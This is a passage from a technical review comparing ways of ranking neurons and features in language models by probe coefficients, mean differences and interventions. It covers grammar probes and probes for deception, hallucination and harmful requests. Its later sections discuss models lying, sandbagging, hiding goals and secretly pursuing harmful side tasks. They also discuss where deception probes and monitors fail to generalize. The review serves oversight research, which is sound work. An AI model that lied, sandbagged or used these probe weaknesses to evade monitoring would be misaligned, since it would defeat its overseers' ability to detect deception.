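
Grammar and object recognition are good places to compare ranking methods because disputed labels can't explain a poor result. People agree that "slept" is in the past tense, but they disagree about what counts as deception. Most direct comparisons date from 2019 to 2023 and used models far smaller than today's. Work from 2025 and 2026 has added tests with correlated concepts and further checks against interventions.

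To score a ranking of units, researchers either train a new classifier on the top-ranked units alone and measure how well it predicts, or change those units while the model runs and measure the effect on the model's output.

### Control tasks

A probe's high accuracy may be partly due to its own ability to learn, not to the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Because these tags are random, a probe can predict them well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its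 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, hidden layer of 1,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, hidden layer of 10 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the large nonlinear probe can memorise almost any labels, which is a good argument for linear probes. The linear probe still gets 71.2% accuracy on random tags, so it memorises a lot too. A unit could therefore get a large coefficient for part of speech just because it helps to recognise a few common words.

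Other researchers accepted the need for such a baseline but criticised its design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language because each word always has the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation. In real English, "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels reveal only what the probe has learned by itself, since activations contain the identity of the word. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, a measure that doesn't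 require tuning the probe's size.

Barez and colleagues present control tasks as a standard baseline, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* adapts them to current models. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position and trains control probes on the result. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The usefulness of such a control depends on how well the researcher guesses the shortcut, which was position here but might be punctuation or an instruction in a dataset about harm or deception.

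### Good classifiers and bad rankings

Selectivity describes a classifier, not a list of units. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed how easily people confuse the two. They studied 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, number and gender, in nine languages and at three layers of two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R. Not every language has every attribute, so this gave 156 settings per model. In each, they ranked the layer's 768 residual-stream coordinates, which they call neurons, in three ways:

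- *Linear.* Order the units by absolute probe coefficient, averaged over the labels, much as Dalvi and colleagues had done.
- *Gaussian.* Model the activations for each label as a normal distribution. This gives a classifier for any subset of units without retraining. Start with the unit that predicts best alone, then keep adding whichever unit improves the prediction most.
- *Mean difference.* Order the units by the gap between their average activations under different labels, which closely matches the pattern described earlier. They call this ranking Probeless.

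Earlier studies had used the same probe to rank units and to evaluate the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov separated these steps by testing each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier. They tested seven rankings: the three originals, the reverse of each, and a random one.

Each classifier did significantly better with top-ranked units than with random ones, and better with random ones than with bottom-ranked ones. Coefficients therefore contain information about which units predict an attribute.

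Comparing accuracies across classifiers was much less reliable. In just over half of the settings, one classifier with a random or even a reversed ranking was more accurate than the other with the ranking made for it. Both the Gaussian and the linear classifier won this way in some settings. Anyone who judged the rankings by accuracy would have mistaken the worst units for the best.

The Gaussian classifier was often more accurate than the linear one because it memorises. Above a certain number of units, it was less selective than the linear classifier in every setting. The settings where it was more accurate with poor units included most of the part-of-speech ones, in which many words, such as pronouns and determiners, belong to small fixed groups that a classifier can memorise. It was less accurate than the linear classifier where few informative units had normally distributed activations,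 and sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common label.

The best ranking for prediction depended on how many units the classifier could use. The Gaussian ranking was best for small sets, even for the linear classifier, but the linear classifier did better with its own ranking for larger sets. When each classifier used its own ranking, the Gaussian classifier did significantly better at 10 and 50 units, but the linear classifier was ahead at 150. The mean-difference ranking gave decent accuracy but usually came last.

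### Turning "sleeps" into "slept"

Neither classifier can show whether the language model uses the selected units. Antverg and Belinkov therefore changed the units and checked which word the model then predicted in English, Spanish and French.

They first tried setting units to zero, but learned little from it. In most settings, they could zero about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the output. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words or stray punctuation. The rankings didn't differ clearly, and in some settings zeroing from the bottom of the list worked better than from the top.

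They then tried *translation*, in the geometric sense of moving a point. To turn a word with attribute value z (say, present tense) into one with value z′ (past tense), they changed each selected unit's activation h_i to

h_i + α_i (q_i(z′) − q_i(z)),

where q_i(z) is the unit's average activation on words with value z. The multiplier α_i falls from 8 for the top-ranked unit to 0 for the lowest-ranked. If a unit averages 0.1 on present-tense words and 0.4 on past-tense words, and it ranks first, its activation rises by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4.

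The intervention should change the attribute and leave the rest of the word alone, so a large change in the output isn't enough. The paper's measure, *correct lemma, wrong value* (CLWV), is the share of predictions that keep the word's dictionary form but change the attribute. If the original word is "makes" and the target attribute is tense, "made" counts as a success, but "make" and "prepared" don't.

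Translation worked far better than zeroing. In layer 2, translating the 50 units with the largest mean differences for Spanish gender gave a CLWV of 37%, while zeroing the same units gave 0%. Each cell in the table of M-BERT results gives the CLWV at the point where changing more units stopped helping, followed by the number of units changed.

| Attribute and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Mean difference |
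|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 2 | 39%, 60 units | 26%, 150 | 38%, 30 |
| English tense, layer 7 | 37%, 50 | 34%, 70 | 34%, 30 |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51%, 60 | 41%, 120 | 46%, 30 |
| Spanish number, layer 2 | 28%, 110 | 19%, 100 | 35%, 60 |
| Spanish number, layer 7 | 26%, 50 | 20%, 40 | 25%, 30 |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23%, 150 | 16%, 140 | 40%, 80 |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29%, 50 | 25%, 80 | 37%, 50 |
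| Spanish gender, layer 7 | 29%, 50 | 31%, 50 | 33%, 30 |
| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 26%, 130 | 16%, 110 | 35%, 60 |

The Gaussian ranking, which had done so well at prediction with small sets, was generally the weakest. The mean-difference ranking went from last to first, usually with fewer units. Its lead was smaller in other models, as a count of the highest CLWV in each of 24 settings shows:

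| Models | Linear | Gaussian | Mean difference | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-BERT | 5 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| XLM-R | 8 | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| Three single-language models | 7 | 2 | 13 | 2 |

For English tense, the linear ranking performed best at every layer in all three rows, sometimes by a wide margin. In layer 7 of XLM-R, it reached 34%, compared with 9% for the mean difference.

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the mean-difference ranking tends to select units that the model uses. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because translation favours that ranking by design. Translation moves each unit in proportion to its mean difference, with larger multipliers for units ranked higher. When the attribute has two values, ranking by mean difference therefore moves the activations as far as any ranking can. A suppressor, whose mean difference is zero, wouldn't move at all, even if the model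 relied on it. Units at the bottom of the mean-difference list should also have little effect, for the same reason. A fairer test would move the activations by the same total distance for every ranking. Since translation put the linear ranking at a disadvantage, its wins on English tense are better evidence for coefficients than they appear from the counts.

The mean-difference units were also less specific. In the Spanish gender example, 49% of predictions changed, but only 37% changed as intended. Someone editing a model would have to weigh the stronger effect against the additional unintended changes.

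### Do the methods agree?

If no test of a ranking is neutral, one could instead check whether different methods select the same units. Fan and colleagues did this for six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, using concepts such as parts of speech. Four of the methods fit a probe (L1, L2, elastic-net and Gaussian). The other two are the mean difference and *intersection over union* (IoU), which measures how often a unit's high activations coincide with the concept. They combined the methods' votes into one list, then scored each method by how much its own top units overlapped with that list, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists).

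| Ranking, for parts of speech in BERT | Accuracy with 30 units | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| L1 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| L2 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.02 |

The elastic net scored 0.51 for agreement and the Gaussian ranking scored 0.17. The mean-difference ranking shared up to 66% of its top units with the elastic net and up to 55% with L1. The L2 ranking shared at most 29% of its top units with any other method, even though its units predicted best.

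Mean differences and L1 coefficients overlap for a simple mathematical reason. If the L1 penalty on a logistic probe starts strong enough to keep every coefficient at zero and is gradually weakened, the first unit to get a non-zero coefficient is the one with the largest mean difference, because changing that unit's coefficient reduces the loss fastest. Later units have to improve on those already in the probe, so the two lists increasingly differ. An L2 penalty doesn't select units this way, and if it is mild, the probe can give large coefficients to units that help only in combination with others. That may be why the L2 units predicted well but were rarely chosen by the other methods.

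Fan and colleagues hypothesise that units selected by several methods are more informative, and they call the mean difference the most consistent method. But agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are correct. Three of the six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalty, so their selections aren't independent, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby". A method that alone found the units a model uses would get a low consistency score. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether changing the selected units affects a model's output.

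Their results by layer are more useful to an auditor. The elastic net's agreement score fell from 0.54 in layer 6 of BERT to 0.39 in layer 12, while the score for the mean difference fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. In the last layer of RoBERTa, the L2 probe scored 0.51 and the L1 probe only 0.35. They suspect that units in the last layers are highly correlated, which would make an L1 probe's selection of units more arbitrary.

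### Image classifiers

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, studied four networks that recognise objects in photographs: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each layer and object class, they divided the units into 16 groups of equal size, based on how much more active each unit was on that class than on others and how active it was overall. They trained a linear probe on each group to recognise the class. Separately, they set the whole group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's list of guesses.

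Probes did well on groups of units that strongly preferred the class and on groups that strongly preferred other classes. But most of the damage came from zeroing a single group, the units that both preferred the class and were very active. Zeroing this group in one layer of AlexNet lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16, while in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101 some other groups mattered too. Hayne and colleagues conclude that the units probes identify are only weakly related to the units whose removal does damage.

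This doesn't directly test a coefficient ranking, because they scored groups by the accuracy of their probes and never compared coefficients within a probe. It is at least as much a warning about mean differences, because a unit's preference for a class is a mean difference, and removing units with a large preference often did little damage.

The choice of intervention also explains part of the mismatch. The less active a unit is, the less setting it to zero changes it. Hayne and colleagues measured damage on images of the class being tested, and units that prefer other classes are relatively inactive on those images, so zeroing them changes little. The network might still use their low activity as a sign that the class is present. Testing this would require activating those units and checking whether recognition gets worse.

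### Planted correlations

Unlike the studies so far, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, December 2025) controlled the correlations between concepts in its data. The researchers wrote a grammar that generates simple English sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). A typical positive science sentence is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." By repeating examples that were both positive and about science, they could set the correlation between those two concepts anywhere from 0 to 1 in the 382,459 training sentences. The concepts were uncorrelated in the test sentences, which would expose any method that had confused them.

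One of their experiments, on the very small language model Pythia-70M, compares ranking units by L1 coefficient with ranking them by mean difference. They selected the top k units from each ranking, trained a new probe on those units and measured how strongly its output correlated with the true labels. Coefficients did better for very small sets, but the mean difference generally overtook them somewhere between 5 and 10 units.

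An invented example shows how a correlation between concepts can mislead a mean difference when k is small. Code sentiment and domain as +1 or −1 and let them correlate at 0.9 in training. Unit 1 equals the sentiment. Unit 2 equals 1.5 times the domain and has nothing to do with sentiment. Between positive and negative sentences, unit 1 differs by 2 on average and unit 2 by 2 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 2.7, so the mean difference picks the wrong unit first. On test sentences, where the concepts are independent, that unit is useless for sentiment. A lasso with λ = 0.1 gives the units coefficients of 0.79 and 0.08, which is the right order. Once k reaches 2, both methods include unit 1 and the advantage disappears. (Standardizing the units would also correct the order in this example.)

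The example doesn't explain why mean differences later perform better. One possible reason is that they keep near-copies that an L1 probe would drop, and averaging these reduces noise. Mueller and colleagues didn't test this explanation and scored these two rankings only on prediction.

They intervened on SAE features, choosing for each concept the feature whose activation correlated with it most. They set that feature to five times its maximum activation and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much every concept changed. Most features predicted only one concept, but changing them also affected unrelated concepts. On average, the intended concept changed only 0.25 to 0.84 times as much as the unrelated concepts combined, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the planted correlation. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output gave larger changes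 but slightly worse separation between intended and unrelated concepts.

This matters for any concept that is entangled with others, as deception probably is with role-play or negative sentiment. A feature can pass a strict test of specificity to one concept and still alter several when someone edits it. Mueller and colleagues found that changing two features together produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, which rules out one explanation, that the features interfere with one another. Their sentences are artificial, their largest model was Gemma-2-2B, and five times the maximum is a drastic change, so the side effects may differ in size in ordinary use.

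### Which ranking wins

| How researchers scored the ranking | Few units | More units |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, Gurnee and colleagues | Mean difference (1 unit) | L1 (8 units) |
| Prediction, Antverg and Belinkov | Gaussian | Linear |
| Prediction, Fan and colleagues | L2 (30 units) | L2 (100 units) |
| Prediction with planted correlations, Mueller and colleagues | L1 | Mean difference, from 5 to 10 units |
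| Translation, Antverg and Belinkov | Usually mean difference | Usually mean difference |

Coefficients are slightly better overall for prediction, but the effect of set size isn't consistent. In principle, the mean difference should be better for choosing a single unit, because it comes closer to measuring how well a unit predicts alone, while coefficients should be better for choosing a larger set, because they favour units that complement one another. The results of Gurnee and colleagues fit this reasoning, but the planted-correlation results of Mueller and colleagues show the opposite pattern. Their concepts were correlated, which hurts the mean difference most when it can choose only one or two units. There is therefore no fixed number of units at which an auditor should switch methods. The auditor has to compare both on data that lacks the other concepts that usually occur with the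 one being tested.

The best list of units for an intervention is different because redundant copies matter more. If an L1 probe keeps only one copy, editing it can fail if the others take over, whereas a mean difference ranks every copy highly. This would favour mean differences even in a fairer test than translation, although none of these studies included one.

More recent work compares coefficients with interventions directly. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks neurons by how much their activation reveals about the label and by how much zeroing them lowers the probability of the correct answer. It points out that the two rankings can disagree because the first is computed without using the model's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected the SAE directions with the largest coefficients in four models and nudged the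 activations along each one. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects of the nudges. A uniform difference in scale wouldn't change the ranking, so the signs are a bigger problem. Depending on the model, between 21% and 50% of the effects went in the opposite direction to the coefficient, and at 50% the sign predicts the direction no better than chance.

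## Whether the ranking survives a new dataset or another kind of deception

Before researchers can label data for a deception probe, they have to choose a scenario, an instruction and a kind of lie, and the coefficient ranking reflects those choices. An auditor with a list of "deception units" therefore needs to know whether other lies would have produced the same list. Few studies have checked. Cavus and colleagues compared lists of hallucination neurons across sets of questions, but most work only reports whether a probe still detects deception on new data, which doesn't show whether the ranking stays the same.

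### Why detection and lists can come apart

Write w and v for the coefficient vectors of two probes, each fitted to its own dataset, and Σ for the covariance matrix of the units. The usual measure of how similar the coefficients are is the cosine, w·v / (‖w‖‖v‖). The correlation between the two probes' scores is

wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv).

Suppose two standardized units, A and B, have a correlation of 0.95, and one probe uses only A while another uses only B. The cosine between the probes' coefficients is 0 and their lists of units don't overlap, but their scores correlate at 0.95, so either probe could replace the other. This correlation between scores is a cosine weighted by covariance. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Ying and colleagues found that the weighted cosine predicts a probe's transfer better than the plain cosine does. Successful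 transfer is therefore weak evidence that two datasets would give the same list.

Failed transfer is also weak evidence that the two datasets would give different lists of units. Suppose a unit is one standard deviation higher on lies in one dataset and one standard deviation lower on lies in the other. A probe that uses only this unit and is trained on the first dataset has an AUC of 0.76 there and 0.24 on the second, but ranking by absolute coefficient gives the unit the same rank in both.

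### The instruction in the training data

In Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance across Natarajan and colleagues' 2,000 deception probes. The layer explained 2.7%, the facts that followed the instructions explained 2.5%, and the choice of which tokens to average explained 0.6%. When they repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

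They also wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The gain varied widely. The AUC rose from 0.374 to 0.697 on one set of lies told under pressure, but only from 0.984 to 0.985 on a game in which the model had instructions to lie.

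The last row of the table overstates the gain, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winning probe by its result on the same dataset. Some of the gain is real, since a probe that won on half of a dataset also came first on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% by chance. On new test dialogues they generated for each type of deception, the probe written for that type beat the generic probe in 12 of 16 cases but was among the best three in only 8. Matching a probe to the type of deception therefore helps, but it doesn't reliably identify the best probe.

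Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive, not particular content. Their results would also fit a probe that is sensitive to the instruction's wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that wording strongly affects probe directions for a related concept, a model's awareness that someone is testing it. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use, wrapped each around identical tasks, and computed mean-difference directions in ten models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while those built from different wordings averaged 0.37.

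Noël didn't rank coordinates, but we can use these numbers to estimate how much two rankings would overlap. If the entries of two directions are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.37, the top 1% of coordinates in one will include about 5% of the top 1% in the other. With a correlation of 0.9995, the overlap is about 96%. The overlap could be larger in real residual streams, which have a few enormous coordinates. Mean differences looked very stable in the earlier comparisons with coefficients, but those comparisons only resampled the texts, which can't reveal that another researcher's wording would have produced a different direction.

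Natarajan and colleagues correlated the probes' scores and didn't compare unit lists either. They found, for example, a group of six deception types with an average correlation of 0.85. As the formula above shows, probes' scores can correlate this strongly without the probes using the same units.

### Removing one direction after another

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had models from the Qwen 2.5 family write arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions. They trained a logistic probe to tell the two kinds of argument apart from the activations at the last token. Then they projected the probe's direction out of the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than guessing. They found about 20 such directions in the 3-billion-parameter model, and nearly 100 in both the 14-billion-parameter model and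 a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek.

Each new direction is normally at right angles to all the earlier ones, which limits how much their top units can overlap. If every direction is scaled so that its squared coefficients sum to 1, the squared coefficients of any one coordinate, added up over n such directions, can't exceed 1. A list of k coordinates therefore accounts for at most k/n of the squared coefficients in the average direction. For ten coordinates, that limit is 10% with 100 directions and 50% with 20. So an auditor who keeps the top ten coordinates from the first probe has a list that matters little to most of the other probes that also worked.

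A model has fewer separate representations of deception than the number of directions suggests. In the earlier signal-plus-noise example, projecting out the probe's coefficients left traces of the concept in both units, so this method would count two directions for a concept that lies along one. Some of the later directions that Boxo and colleagues found may be such leftovers, and the last ones must have been barely better than chance. Leftover directions still matter for ranking units by coefficient, because each is a coefficient vector and gives its own ranking. Boxo and colleagues didn't compare the units across directions.

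### Different kinds of lie

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on replies that contained fabrications, omissions or exaggerations. They tested the probes on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models produced. No single type of training lie gave the best probe on every dataset. At the deeper of two layers in Mistral Small 24B, training on fabrications gave the best probe for a game of persuading the user, while training on omissions gave the best probe for two datasets about dangerous knowledge. Training on all three types together was never best. Using SAE features instead of ordinary activations didn't help. In Gemma 2 27B, the logistic probe's AUC averaged 0.50 on ordinary activations and 0.48 on SAE features.

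In one dataset, the model falsely claims not to know the answers to hazardous questions. Most of the probes had an AUC between 0.12 and 0.19 on this dataset, so they usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model's representation of a fabrication is inverted when it falsely denies dangerous knowledge.

Al Zami and colleagues have evidence for a simpler explanation. In the version of this dataset for Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge separates lies from honest replies with an AUC of 0.916, without using any activations. A probe trained on confident false claims could therefore score honest replies as more deceptive than lies because it responds to confident wording. To remove this cue, they compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer."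 They tested directions made by averaging a model's activations while it played honest and deceptive characters. In both Llama and Qwen, their three main directions separated these identically worded lies and honest replies no better than random directions could. These directions are mean differences, so replacing coefficients with mean differences doesn't solve the problem.

Neither study compared its lists of units. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the units with large coefficients are the ones that generalize. Its units are the principal components of the activations in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on deceptive role-play and tested them on other scenarios, including *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance) and reports that hide insider trading.

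| What the role-play probe could use | Insider-trading reports (AUC) | Sandbagging (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components that a language model judged to be general | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| 13 or 14 components chosen with labels from the test scenario | 0.929 | 0.832 |

A small set of components does generalize, but selecting by coefficient didn't find it. When Yoo and Skapars kept only the components with the largest standardized coefficients in the role-play probe, the new probe transferred about as well as the one using all activations. They also tried the components with the largest coefficients in a probe trained on the test scenario itself. A role-play probe restricted to these did well on insider trading but did worse than guessing on sandbagging. The language model, by contrast, was given only texts on which each component was high or low, and it rated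 how general the contrast seemed.

This is direct evidence against using coefficients to find units that generalize, but it comes from one model and one training set, and principal components may behave differently from neurons. The bottom row shows only what is possible with labels from the test scenario, which nobody would have when preparing for an unknown kind of deception.

### Hallucination neurons in six domains

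*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* applied the method of *H-Neurons* to five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each of six domains, it used 1,000 questions, labelled wrong answers as hallucinations and chose the L1 penalty by cross-validation. It then tested every probe on every domain. The AUC averaged 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains.

| Training domain | Task | AUC, same domain | Average AUC, other five |
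|---|---|---|---|
| General | trivia, free answer | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| Legal | multiple choice | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Financial | three kinds of sentiment | 0.811 | 0.555 |
| Science | multiple choice | 0.802 | 0.584 |
| Moral reasoning | two-way judgement | 0.846 | 0.575 |
| Code | vulnerable or not | 0.585 | 0.507 |

The gap appeared in all five models and ranged from 0.160 to 0.294. A hallucination detector trained on trivia shouldn't be used on legal or financial questions without new labels.

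The study also concludes that different domains involve different populations of neurons, but it doesn't report how much the lists from different domains overlap. Refitting a probe on the same domain with a different random seed gave an average Jaccard overlap of 0.467, which means that two lists of equal length shared about 64% of their neurons. Any overlap between domains should be compared with that figure rather than with a perfect match. Some probes also scored far below chance when tested on another domain. In Nemotron 4B, for instance, the code probe had an AUC of 0.210 on moral questions. The study treats such results as evidence of conflicting mechanisms, but the same neurons with coefficients of opposite sign would also produce them.

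The tasks differ in format as well as subject, so the word "domain" is misleading. Law and science transferred to each other best, at 0.698 and 0.722, and the study suggests this is because both rely on structured reasoning. But they are also the only two multiple-choice tasks. In the tasks with two possible answers, a probe may be able to predict mistakes without detecting hallucination. If most of a model's mistakes on code are cases where it answers "vulnerable", a probe can predict mistakes by detecting that answer. A cue like this could easily reverse on another task.

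Changing only the prompt also changed the lists of selected neurons. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on trivia raised the number selected from 71 to 171 in Phi 3.5 and lowered it from 131 to 55 in Nemotron. In each model, the Jaccard overlap between the two lists can therefore be at most about 0.42. Part of the difference may come from the penalty, which was chosen separately for each probe.

### Task format and trigger words

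Harmful requests seem easier to label than lies, but probes for them can also learn features other than harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last layer of several models to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. Accuracy was nearly always above 99% on prompts from the same sources, but a simple word-counting classifier usually exceeded 95%, so the task hardly required a language model's activations. Accuracy fell sharply on malicious prompts from new sources. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B recognised only 0.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. That probe was trained on malicious questions and ordinary instructions, so it may have classified the instructions in HarmBench as harmless because of their form. These accuracies depend on a fixed threshold, so the probes may have been better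 at ranking prompts than at classifying them.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified only 20.6% of the harmless rewrites of one dataset as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless requests to change their structure, the probe classified 96.0% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words. The top units in such a probe could represent a style of request rather than harmfulness, but this is an inference, because Wang and colleagues didn't rank units.

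Rewriting prompts is a better test than subtracting the suspected cue from the activations. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took the subtraction approach in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, using one dataset each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then used regression to remove from the activations whatever they could predict from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to chance, about 33.5%, and they conclude that the probe had detected only format.

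This conclusion goes too far. Each type of reasoning came from exactly one dataset, so removing information about the source also removed information about the label, and accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three types perfectly. The experiment shows that the data can't distinguish format from reasoning, which is reason enough not to interpret the probe's coefficients. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) avoids the problem by changing the format alone. When ordinary requests were rewritten in the format of a benchmark, a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training on pairs that separated format from context corrected this. An auditor can do the same before ranking units by including every format in both classes.

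### Detectors that do transfer

Recent probes detect deception much better than the failures above might suggest. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model says something it has reason to believe is false. They tested their probes on agents that secretly pursue a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. The probes' AUC was 0.987 in one environment and 0.980 in another, slightly above the best monitors that read only the agents' actions (0.977 and 0.976). Performance rose with the amount of training data.

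The probes also worked when the wording of an answer couldn't reveal a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that each denied having a particular hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. The probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. It may have been detecting other differences between the two models, but this is less likely because, in another test, the probes distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals with an AUC of up to 0.997.

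The strongest of these probes is a small transformer that takes input from six layers and many tokens at once. It has no single coefficient for each unit, so it can't be used to rank units by coefficient. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't compare unit lists for their simpler probes. Their results are encouraging for monitoring but don't help an auditor choose which neurons to inspect.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, did use ordinary logistic probes. They gave agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and checked the agents' final reports against what had actually happened. Another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then read the transcripts while the probes read its activations. On transcripts from Gemini, the probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.979, but its usefulness depended heavily on the threshold:

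| False alarms allowed per honest turn | Deceptive transcripts caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

The two columns use different denominators. Transcripts averaged 16 turns across the benchmark. If false alarms were independent across turns, a rate of 5% per turn would flag about 56% of honest transcripts of that length, and a rate of 1% would flag about 15%. There were only 37 deceptive transcripts. GLM was reading another model's words, so the probe can't have detected the deceiving model's internal state. The study reports only detection, so it is unknown whether the same units would rank highest for another agent or another kind of false report.

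The detectors that Al Zami and colleagues tested on Liars' Bench also performed poorly at similarly strict thresholds. When the thresholds let them flag only 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none caught half of the lies in any model.

*Rift* (2026) goes furthest in separating deception detection from lists of units. It describes each activation vector by its cosine similarity to the activations for 48 fixed prompts. Each probe coefficient therefore belongs to a prompt, and the probe can transfer between models that have no units in common. Probes trained on role-play lies and tested on a bluffing game, or the reverse, scored 0.821 on average, and a probe trained on English lies detected lies in four other languages with an AUC of 1.000. Controlling for length gave mixed results across model families.

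## Intervention tests on truthfulness, hallucination and harmful requests

A detector can work on new data without identifying which units an auditor should edit, and only interventions can show which ones those are. Most direct intervention tests on safety-relevant behaviour date from 2026. Their results are hard to compare because the tests rank units in different ways and their controls vary widely in quality.

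### Truth features in Gemma

Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct short factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether "True" or "False" had the higher probability as its next word. Their probe was a direction in the layer-20 residual stream that separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. The internal units were the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for that layer.

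They ranked the features by alignment and by sensitivity. *Alignment* is |w·d_j|, where w is the probe's vector and d_j is feature j's dictionary column. *Sensitivity* is how strongly the model's preference for "True" responds to a small change in the feature's activation, ignoring the sign and averaging over statements. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance would produce fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but their top features mostly differ.

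Tiwari and colleagues then removed 16 features at a time by subtracting each feature's f_j·d_j from the residual stream, where f_j is the feature's activation. The table gives the share of answers that flipped and the relative change in the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
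| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model uses something along that direction. Most of it lies outside the 16 features most aligned with the probe.

Those features flipped more answers than random ones, but this is weak evidence because most SAE features are inactive on any one token, so removing 16 random ones usually changes almost nothing. A better comparison is with the features that rank high on both lists. These flipped twice as many answers as the most aligned features, even though removing them took away only 5.7% of the activation vector's length, against 13.9% for the most aligned features. The size of the disturbance therefore doesn't explain the difference, and a feature can be important to the probe but have little effect on the model's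 answers. The gap was narrower when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Features on both lists then flipped 12.2% of answers, while the same number of aligned features from outside the sensitivity list flipped 8.5%.

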